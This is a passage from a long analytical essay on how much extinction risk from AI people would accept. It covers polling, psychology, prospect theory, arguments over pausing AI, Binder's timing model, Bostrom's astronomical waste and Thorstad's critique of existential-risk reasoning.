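People's existing beliefs showed a similar pattern. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future for humanity thought extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). So did those who described themselves as optimistic in general (0.32). This is some evidence that optimists take extinction more seriously, however likely they think it is.

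The experiment doesn't show that optimists would accept less AI risk, because in it humanity reaches the wonderful future without taking a gamble. The future without AI is then about as good as the future with it, so the formula gives a very low acceptable risk. Someone who believes that only AI can bring about such a future faces a different choice. Finding out how they would decide would require a version in which humanity must risk extinction to reach the utopia and otherwise carries on much as it does now.

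### What the polls ask

An online poll of Americans by Public First for Politico came closer to asking how much AI risk people would accept. It ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, during the public argument that followed the warnings from Anthropic employees. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the results. Of the respondents, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46 per cent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 per cent saw a small one and 7 per cent saw none. To make AI safer, 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37 per cent would take the risk for the sake of American leadership. A pause in developing more advanced systems was favoured by 48 per cent, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

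These figures imply that at least 15 per cent of respondents saw a moderate or greater danger but did not support a pause. The question about American leadership is the poll's closest measure of acceptable risk, but it gives no probability and brings in rival countries. People may accept the risk because they think another country would build the same systems with less care, rather than because they think the risk is small or worthwhile in itself.

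Other polls show that the public is worried about AI but does not reject it outright. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it may bring. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Like the AI researchers' answers about speed, these results do not show how much risk people would accept if developers slowed down or took precautions.

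Hopes for AI are also a weak guide to the policies people want. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults about AI's regulation and its likely effect on the country over the next ten years (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Of those who expected a very negative effect, 83 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive effect. Only 7 per cent of the sample, or about 90 people, were that hopeful, so the second figure could be off by ten points in either direction.

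### Temperament and hopes for the future

Personality seems to affect how people expect AI to turn out. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 American residents by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. People who were agreeable, had higher self-esteem or better social skills, or were more familiar with technology had more favourable views of AI's impact, while neurotic and lonely people had less favourable views. Most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", but they answered in June 2023, and polls from 2026 suggest that the public has since become more worried.

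This fits the idea that a gloomy temperament raises a person's estimate of AI risk. Guingrich and Graziano did not ask what respondents expected without AI, so their study cannot show whether a gloomy temperament also raises the level of risk a person would accept.

A German study suggests that people's support for AI may depend more on its benefits than on its dangers. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports that Philipp Brauner and colleagues showed 1,100 people 15 scenarios each from a set of 71, such as AI making art or fighting wars within ten years. Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of whether people saw a scenario as positive or negative. Perceived risk mattered less, and perceived likelihood had no significant effect. Benefit and risk together explained over 96 per cent of the variation, though the figure may be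 so high partly because "beneficial" is close in meaning to "positive". If the same held for extinction, persuading people that the danger is greater would change their support for AI less than persuading them that the benefits are smaller. But people may weigh risks differently when everyone's survival is at stake.

For *Beliefs about a brighter future for all humanity as an evolutionary adaptation*, Haas, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked 18,981 people in 68 nations how well humanity will be doing in 1,000 years compared with now. People in countries with a history of more infectious disease were more hopeful, and differences in wealth, climate and population density did not explain the pattern. The University of Georgia's *Countries with higher disease risk think more positively about the future* reports that people in Angola, Vietnam and Venezuela tended to expect a better future for humanity,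 while those in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea expected it to be about the same as the present. The researchers think that a hopeful view of the future may help people cope with danger.

If they are right, someone can find the present hard and still expect humanity to do very well in the end. It is unclear whether such a person would be in a hurry to build AI or content to wait, because the survey did not distinguish a future with AI from one without it.

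### Why a bleak outlook might encourage gambling

Prospect theory offers one possible link between pessimism and risk-taking. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have or expect to have. In one of their experiments, 80 per cent of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. Given a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent preferred the gamble, even though it would cost them more on average.

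The reference point can make a large difference to the acceptable risk. Suppose that a future with successful AI is worth 100, extinction 0 and the future without AI 60. Someone who decides by expected value should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, and that the felt value of each grows with its size raised to the power 0.88. A person who regards 60 as normal sees AI as a chance to gain 40 at the risk of losing 60. Leaving aside the theory's further claim that people overweight small probabilities, this person goes ahead when

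p < 40^0.88 / (40^0.88 + 2.25 × 60^0.88),

which is about 24 per cent. A person who had always counted on a future worth 100 sees 60 as a loss of 40, and AI as a chance to avoid it. For them the threshold is (40/100)^0.88, or about 45 per cent. These two people agree about the value of every outcome and differ only in what they take for granted.

None of the studies above tests this explanation on AI. Kahneman and Tversky asked about sums of money with known probabilities, and people may not treat the end of humanity the same way. Researchers could test it by describing the same future without AI to two groups, as a decline to one and as normal life to the other, and asking both for the highest risk from AI they would accept.

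People may also tolerate catastrophe because they expect something to survive it. Billet and colleagues' results fit this idea, but only one of their five categories of risk included AI. PsyPost describes related experiments on belief in an immortal soul. In one, strong believers in the soul were less likely to agree with an article predicting the end of the world after a questionnaire had made them think about symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through children or achievements. Perhaps they found the prediction easier to accept when the soul was their only hope of surviving it. That experiment had only 80 participants and concerned the end of the world in general.

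Pessimists may also let risks go ahead because they have given up. In research for the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, Americans with extremely negative beliefs about society's future were less motivated to vote and took less part in other political activities. Billet and colleagues found that people who think the end is near support extreme action, but both findings can be true because supporting martial law in a questionnaire takes no effort. A resigned person might do nothing to stop AI even though they think the risk is far too high, and a survey that measured only political activity would make them look willing to accept the risk.

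*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective themes. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives. The test does not show which of these explains the result, and people may fail to act on a warning without having decided that the risk is worth taking.

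## Pessimism about a future without AI as a reason to accept the risk

Some people have thought hard about the risk from AI and concluded that it is worth taking, because they expect humanity to do badly without AI. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in 2023. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but he expected the future to be "short and grim" if humanity never gets AI, with a chance of over 50 per cent that within a century we are "dead or careening towards Venezuela".

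His argument has four premises:

1. If humanity builds advanced AI, there is about a 20 per cent chance that it destroys the world.
2. If humanity never builds it, extinction or severe decline within a century is more likely than not. Most probably people kill themselves off with synthetic biology. Otherwise some mixture of stagnation, authoritarianism, mob rule, falling fertility and genetic decline impoverishes the world and rots its institutions.
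3. These dangers need a few generations to become critical, and AI would arrive before then and change the situation completely.
4. Almost nothing else could do the same. The one other candidate Alexander knows of is genetic enhancement, which he thinks is even easier to ban.

Alexander thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of collapse, so he rejects the argument that AI should come as fast as possible because 20 is less than 50. His premises are about never having AI, so they cannot show that having it soon is better than having it later.

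Ben Millwood, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the paragraph in November 2024 in *Ben Millwood's Quick takes*. He found it "very alarming" and far more pessimistic than his own view that the risk from sources other than AI is fairly low. He did not claim to have refuted it, but wrote that it is important to know whether Alexander is right. Millwood also suspects that some people who build AI despite fearing it share this pessimism but treat it as too obvious to discuss, so neither side notices how much of the dispute over pausing depends on it.

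### How dangerous the world is without AI

In the threshold formula, Alexander's second premise implies a low value for W, the future without AI. Suppose that success with AI is worth 100, as is a future without AI that escapes all the dangers he lists, and that extinction and decline are each worth 0. A 50 per cent chance of extinction or decline without AI then makes W 50, and someone who decides by expected value should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

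Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2026 imply a roughly 5 per cent chance that something other than AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe ended in extinction, W would be 95 and the acceptable risk 5 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, Alexander's main worry, at about 1 in 30 over the next century. However, the institute's question left out slow decline, which accounts for part of Alexander's figure.

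Natural disasters add almost nothing to the risk of extinction in a future without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that puts the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the alternative to making AI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit", but at that rate the expected wait would be very long.

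Jeffrey Heninger replied to Alexander in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. He agrees that the listed problems are real but thinks none of them comes close to a 50 per cent chance of death or dystopia within a century. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power plants, beyond those already under way, until 2023. That person might have guessed that the cause was a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulation made the plants uneconomical, and growth continued in other industries. The example shows that a society can do without a technology that once seemed essential. It is weaker evidence about engineered pandemics, which could happen however well the rest of the economy is doing. Heninger admits that he is mostly explaining an intuition, and so is Alexander, who gives no calculation for his 50 per cent.

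### Whether a decline would last

"Dead" differs from "careening towards Venezuela" because a country can recover from economic ruin. Suppose that 30 of Alexander's 50 percentage points stand for extinction and 20 for decline. If a declining world is worth nothing, the acceptable risk is 50 per cent. If it recovers completely, the acceptable risk is still 30 per cent, which is more than his estimate of the risk from AI. For someone who assigned 5 points to extinction and 45 to decline, a complete recovery would lower the acceptable risk from 50 per cent to 5. They should refuse a 20 per cent risk as long as declining societies keep more than two-thirds of their value. Whether decline is permanent therefore matters more when a pessimist's case depends mainly on decline instead of pandemics.

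Several recent versions of the argument for accepting AI risk assume that humanity would decline without AI. In 2025 the investor Peter Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that "we should be trying AI and that the alternative is total stagnation", according to Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's thinking, adds that he regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

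*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes the same claim about the very long run. In its example, humanity gives up on advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes humanity out. That future achieves perhaps a billionth of the possible value, so the essay classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe nearly as bad as extinction. With W that close to zero, almost any risk from AI becomes acceptable. This result depends on the claim that humanity would find no other way to reach the stars in 100,000 years and would never change its mind about AI. The essay supports this claim mainly by listing problems that look too hard for unaided humans today.

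Falling fertility offers a more concrete reason to expect stagnation. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde says in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Derek Thompson, that the world's fertility rate probably fell below the replacement level in 2023 for the first time in history. Thailand would shrink from 63 million people to 2 million in 200 years if its fertility rate stayed at 0.8 children per woman and it had no immigration. A smaller population would have fewer inventors, and the economist Charles Jones told Stanford GSB that better education could not make up for the loss, because one highly educated person cannot replace a billion people who include an Einstein or an Edison.

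The economist Robin Hanson forecasts in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that the world's population will peak in about 30 years and that innovation will then slow to a halt, plausibly for many centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the population has fallen too far. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he predicts that insular groups with high fertility, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will eventually make the population grow again, though they will probably discard many of the values and innovations that people now hold dear. On an impersonal view, a few lost centuries matter little if civilisation then resumes its course, but demographic forecasts cannot settle whether a civilisation with such different values would have done so.

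Falling birth rates have not harmed economic growth so far. The Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) summarises a comparison of countries since 1950 by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues. A birth rate one percentage point lower went with about 22 per cent more output per working-age adult 40 years later, and total output was no lower. Firms short of young workers had invested in labour-saving technology. But populations will soon fall much faster. China's working-age population may drop from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. A ban on advanced AI would take away the most powerful labour-saving technology available when the shortage of workers was greatest.

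Even someone pessimistic about fertility has little reason to want AI a few years sooner. *Low fertility is a degrowth paradise* predicts a decline so gradual that there may never be a crisis to alert people to the problem. If Hanson's dates are right, AI delayed by ten years would still arrive before the population peaked.

### Whether AI would remove the other dangers

Alexander assumes that successful AI would deal with the threats he lists, but his case for building it doesn't require that. On his figures of 20 per cent risk with AI and 50 per cent without, building AI is better than never building it if successful AI removes more than a quarter of the other dangers. If it removed exactly a quarter, those dangers would fall from 50 per cent to 37.5, and the chance of a good outcome would be 0.8 × 0.625, or 50 per cent, the same as without AI. Someone who puts the danger without AI at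 5 per cent could not justify a 20 per cent risk even if AI removed all of that danger.

AI might also increase some of these dangers before it reduces them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize complete control of a country. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but those people would control it. This matters for Alexander's argument because the danger of authoritarianism is one of his reasons for wanting AI. The danger of engineered pandemics may also grow at first if AI helps attackers before it helps defenders.

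Some supporters of a pause accept part of the argument. One, interviewed in *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing*, would tolerate a slightly higher risk because AI could help with climate change and eventually with nuclear war. But solving those problems might take several more generations of models, each with its own risk, and this person thinks the added danger would then start to cancel out the benefit.

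Humanity can also reduce the other dangers directly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends working on every source of existential risk and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. If this succeeds, W rises, which strengthens the case for patience.

### Waiting instead of refusing

Few people who want to stop AI now want to stop it forever. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, for example, proposes holding off until people are far more confident that it is safe. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how background risk and transition risk change over time. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling them state risk and step risk, and "transition risk" is Ord's term.

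Background risk is a reason to hurry because it grows with time. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the transition safer.

If background risk never falls, permanently refusing AI eventually ends in catastrophe, though possibly not for a long time. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if each advanced technology is an experiment with a fixed risk of disaster, stagnation can lower the total risk by avoiding the experiments altogether, while running them sooner doesn't change it.

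Damon Binder combined the two kinds of risk in a simple model in 2021, on which Gan and Bostrom have since built. Let r be the yearly background risk and q(t) the chance that AI is safe if humanity builds it after waiting t years. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then succeeds is

e^(−rt) × q(t).

Waiting longer improves this chance as long as q′(t)/q(t) > r. Humanity should therefore wait until the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe transition has fallen to the yearly background risk.

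Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by about a tenth each year, so that it equals 0.2e^(−0.1t). Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe transition from 80 per cent to about 82, a proportional gain of over 2 per cent, which justifies accepting a background risk of 1 per cent for that year. Later years bring smaller gains, and the best time to go ahead is when the transition risk has fallen to r/(r + 0.1), where r is the yearly background risk. The table shows the results for three levels of background risk. The middle one is the constant yearly rate that gives Alexander's 50 per cent over a century, if all of that 50 per cent is counted as extinction.

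| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Transition risk accepted then | Chance of success | Longest wait that still beats going at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% | 223 years |
| 0.7% | 11 years | 6% | 86% | 31 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% | 19 years |

Building AI at once gives an 80 per cent chance of success in every case. Even with Alexander's pessimism about a future without AI, the best choice in the model is to wait about 11 years and accept a risk of about 6 per cent, well below the 20 per cent he expects. If the dangers take generations to build up, as he believes, the early years of waiting are less dangerous than a constant rate implies, and the best wait is longer. The calculation supports his refusal to endorse acceleration.

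The recommendation depends just as heavily on how fast safety improves. At Alexander's rate of background risk, waiting is worthwhile from the start only if the transition risk falls by at least 2.8 per cent a year. Someone who thinks safety research is making no progress, or can advance only by studying more powerful models, should go ahead at once. In Gan's far more hopeful scenario, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the transition risk fell that fast in Binder's model, the best wait would be about 17 months even with a background risk of 1 per cent, and the risk accepted at the end would be around 0.3 per cent.

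Waiting is harder in practice than in the model for two reasons. First, Gan notes that a pause removes the danger of advancing to a stronger model but not the yearly danger of running the current one. Second, Gan cites an estimate that if the leading AI developers halted, their closest foreign rival would catch up in about a year, so a country acting alone cannot wait 8 years, let alone 30.

Binder also notes that people who care mainly about their own survival, or their country's, face a higher background risk than humanity does, since a nuclear war could destroy them without ending the species. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year for humanity and 1 per cent for a threatened government, the government will go ahead with the transition once the transition risk falls to 9 per cent, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to 1 per cent. Sharing a safety technique could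 then do harm by lowering the transition risk just enough for the government to go ahead.

### Pauses that do not end

Delaying AI helps only if the delay eventually ends. Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that it might not. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would impose restrictions that had no fixed end date and delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

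Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody builds it, which is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States. Barnett also lists moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but he expects a pause on AI to be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions, so a rule that demanded proof might never be satisfied. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which would give governments a reason to keep extending the pause.

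Barnett does not consider it particularly plausible that humanity never builds AI, and his 10 to 50 per cent is not an estimate of that chance. On Alexander's figures, a delay of a little over ten years is close to the best option in the table. But in most of Heninger's historical examples, technologies were held back worldwide for about 50 years. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, a 50-year pause leaves a 95 per cent chance of success. At Alexander's rate it leaves 71 per cent, which is worse than not pausing at all. So the more pessimistic people are about a world without AI, the more it matters to them that a pause ends on time.

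A long pause in AI development might also make the world without AI worse. Barnett thinks that sustaining one for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. In 2023 he noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and that in computer vision the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. Training a dangerous system would eventually be cheap enough for almost anyone, and any country that broke the agreement to pause could become immensely rich. Governments have not managed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one.

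Heninger replies that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives regulators something to control, and that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent had moved elsewhere. A commenter on Barnett's essay objects more simply that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. If so, weak enforcement would probably lead to a delay of uncertain length, which is much less frightening than either a police state or the permanent loss of AI. The delay could still end badly if development resumed in the countries that cared least about safety.

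By January 2026, Barnett's case for accelerating AI rested largely on the medical and economic benefits for billions of people alive today, rather than on pessimism about a future without AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that even a well-managed pause would harm these people, because they would keep ageing and dying while it lasted.

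## A vast and good future as a reason for caution

According to the longtermist argument that Barnett rejects, humanity's future could last so long that making it more likely matters far more than making it come sooner. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the classic version of this argument, and begins by working out how much is lost through delay.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each star, roughly the present population of the Earth, so the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling these stars means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means over ten trillion fewer lives. For his higher estimate, Bostrom assumes that human minds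 run on computers instead of in bodies. If the energy of one star can power 10⁴² operations a second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds, and he puts the loss from a second's delay at about 10²⁹ lives.

These figures look like a case for the fastest possible progress. Bostrom concludes instead that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first, because galaxies last for billions of years and no policy is likely to delay their settlement by more than decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years. One point less existential risk is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. (It is worth slightly more if success is uncertain, because the years lost to delay might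 never have come anyway.)

The number of people does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the years gained and the years lost. A future with a trillionth of the population would give the same answer as long as it lasted a billion years. The argument therefore depends on how long the future lasts, and on an impersonal view that gives distant lives roughly the same weight as present ones. Bostrom accepts that someone with a person-affecting view would care much more about speed. He also assumes that a catastrophe ends everything of value, but *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that AI systems that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own.

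(The phrase has since changed its meaning. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually mean the loss from extinction.)

If Bostrom is right, lost time hardly lowers W, the value of the future if AI is delayed. Only dangers during the delay lower it significantly, which is why background risk is the only drawback of waiting in Binder's timing model.

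### Optimists who want to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the clearest example of people who combine high hopes for humanity with a very high estimate of the risk from AI. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say they are much keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and many other technologies. They expect that they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They think the future will probably be wonderful for everyone if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

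Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that making it safe was a separate problem. He and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, arguing that humanity can take the time to do the job properly instead of rushing and losing everything.

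Yudkowsky and Soares's optimism about humanity's future makes them more cautious about AI, because they think a catastrophe would destroy a splendid future and they expect humanity to survive and prosper while it waits. If waiting keeps a 95 per cent chance of the same future, they should accept a risk of at most 5 per cent from building AI now. They could therefore be badly wrong about the size of the danger and still be right to oppose building it now. They make this point themselves, writing that a fifty-fifty chance of everyone dying would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response.

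Some people who fear superintelligence don't expect other technologies to prove ruinous, contrary to Nielsen's impression that the two views go together. They deny that temperament has much to do with their views, and regard themselves as neither optimists nor pessimists by disposition. When they call themselves "optimistic" about a technology, they mean that they think it more promising than most people do.

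The most doubtful part of their position is that waiting would do little harm. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, and Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition, which would presumably take decades. Meanwhile, the other technologies they favour would advance, including nanotechnology, which Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a transcribed talk, treats as a possible existential threat. He reasons that superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the reverse, so it is better to face superintelligence first. Someone who expected nanotechnology to kill everyone soon might want to "try the AI wildcard" as early as possible. Bostrom didn't expect that, and his best guess in 2014 was that AI should arrive a little more slowly than it otherwise would.

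### When a high risk lowers the stakes

Many people who worry about existential risk are less optimistic about humanity's other prospects than Yudkowsky and Soares. Toby Ord, for example, puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the higher the risk, the less important it usually is to reduce it, though the opposite seems natural.

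He starts with a simple model of Ord's. Suppose that each century of human existence is worth v, and that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century. It survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

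Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If a programme cuts a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, the value of the future rises from 4v to 0.82 × 5v, or 4.1v, where v is the value of one century. If it cuts a 2 per cent risk by a tenth, to 1.8 per cent, the value rises from 49v to 0.982 × 50v, or 49.1v. Both gains are a tenth of a century's value. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's value, because the people it saved would face the same danger in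 the next.

Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist than to an optimist. The reduction is worth 0.01v/r, which is the value of a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 per cent and of five centuries if it is 0.2 per cent.

Applied to AI, the model removes most of Bostrom's reason for patience. Suppose that other dangers carry a risk of 20 per cent a century whether or not humanity builds AI, that AI's arrival carries a one-off risk of 20 per cent, and that successful AI would make every century twice as valuable. If v is the value of an ordinary century, a future with successful AI is worth 8v, and lowering the transition risk by one percentage point gains 0.08v. Waiting a year replaces an 80 per cent chance of a doubly valuable year with a certain ordinary one, an expected loss of 0.006v. A one-point reduction in risk is therefore worth a delay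 of about 13 years, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million.

Thorstad then asks whether growth could make the argument work. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows over time | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
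| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row roughly describes a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a constant speed. Growth raises the value of safety at every level of risk, but raises it much more for people who think the risk is low. A gain of 60 centuries is still large for a reduction in risk of two percentage points, so a pessimist who expects settlement to start soon can accept part of Bostrom's argument. Thorstad doubts that expansion would be so fast, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink.

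Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of impatience. When people die, their children can still enjoy what they saved, but nobody can after an extinction. In their model, a family of constant size therefore discounts future benefits at exactly the rate of extinction risk. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit a century away keeps 90 per cent of its weight, compared with 13 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent a year. People who learn that the danger is greater than they thought become less willing to invest in preventing it. As in Thorstad's simple model, this result depends on the risk never changing.

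### Why the danger might pass

A pessimist can escape Thorstad's conclusion by holding that we live in a time of perils, a period in which existential risk is high but after which it will fall to a very low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and that a future starting after them would be worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains an additional

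f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The factor (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. This falls to 2.8 if the danger lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Cutting the risk is therefore worth many centuries only if the time of perils is short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

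Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is an extreme case of this model. It follows if the danger ends within this century and the risk afterwards is about one in ten million per century, so that the future lasts a billion years on average. Anyone who uses the figure needs a reason to expect such a large fall in risk.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, with better institutions and more concern for the future. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom could cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He considers greater international unity as an example. China and India each already contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, so a single world government would protect less than seven times as many people as either country's government does. Even a twentyfold increase, he argues, would fall far short of what the pessimist needs. This reply seems to underrate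 unity, because countries also build dangerous weapons in response to their rivals, and a single world government would have none.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these add very little to existential risk. Most of the risk in Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from human activity, especially engineered pandemics and AI. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence which had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but humanity will not have any for millennia, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

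### Growth as a way through

Thorstad considers the argument from economic growth one of the best for a time of perils. In Aschenbrenner's original version, growth at first makes the world more dangerous, but as people become richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Economists call this rise and fall in risk a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar one for pollution.

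Thorstad objected that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most pessimists fear new technologies. He added that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also direct them towards it. He also argued that governments tend to underspend on protection that benefits the whole world.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the model in 2024 so that technology raises the risk and society can lower it by giving up some consumption. They believe this answers Thorstad's criticism. They mainly argue that if each level of technology has its own yearly risk, humanity is safer if it passes through the dangerous levels quickly. If a disaster set technology back to its 1924 level, for example, the yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

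In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the one before. Otherwise the appeal of further consumption keeps pace with the value of safety, and the risk falls too slowly or levels off. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips a decade in which the risk would have totalled 1.1 per cent.

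On the same numbers, if all technology stood still for ten years and risk stayed at today's level, humanity's chance of survival would fall by only about 0.65 percentage points. If AI's arrival carried a further 20 per cent risk, reducing that risk to 19 per cent would be enough to make the halt worthwhile.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from developing a technology, such as the transition risk from AI. Faster development has an ambiguous effect on these risks. Doubling the speed of development halves the number of dangerous years, so if it also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. People who fear a race to build AI believe something like the second case, since hurried developers have less time to find and correct mistakes. Ideal safety policy could still make faster development safer in some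 of these cases, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't claim that it would in general.

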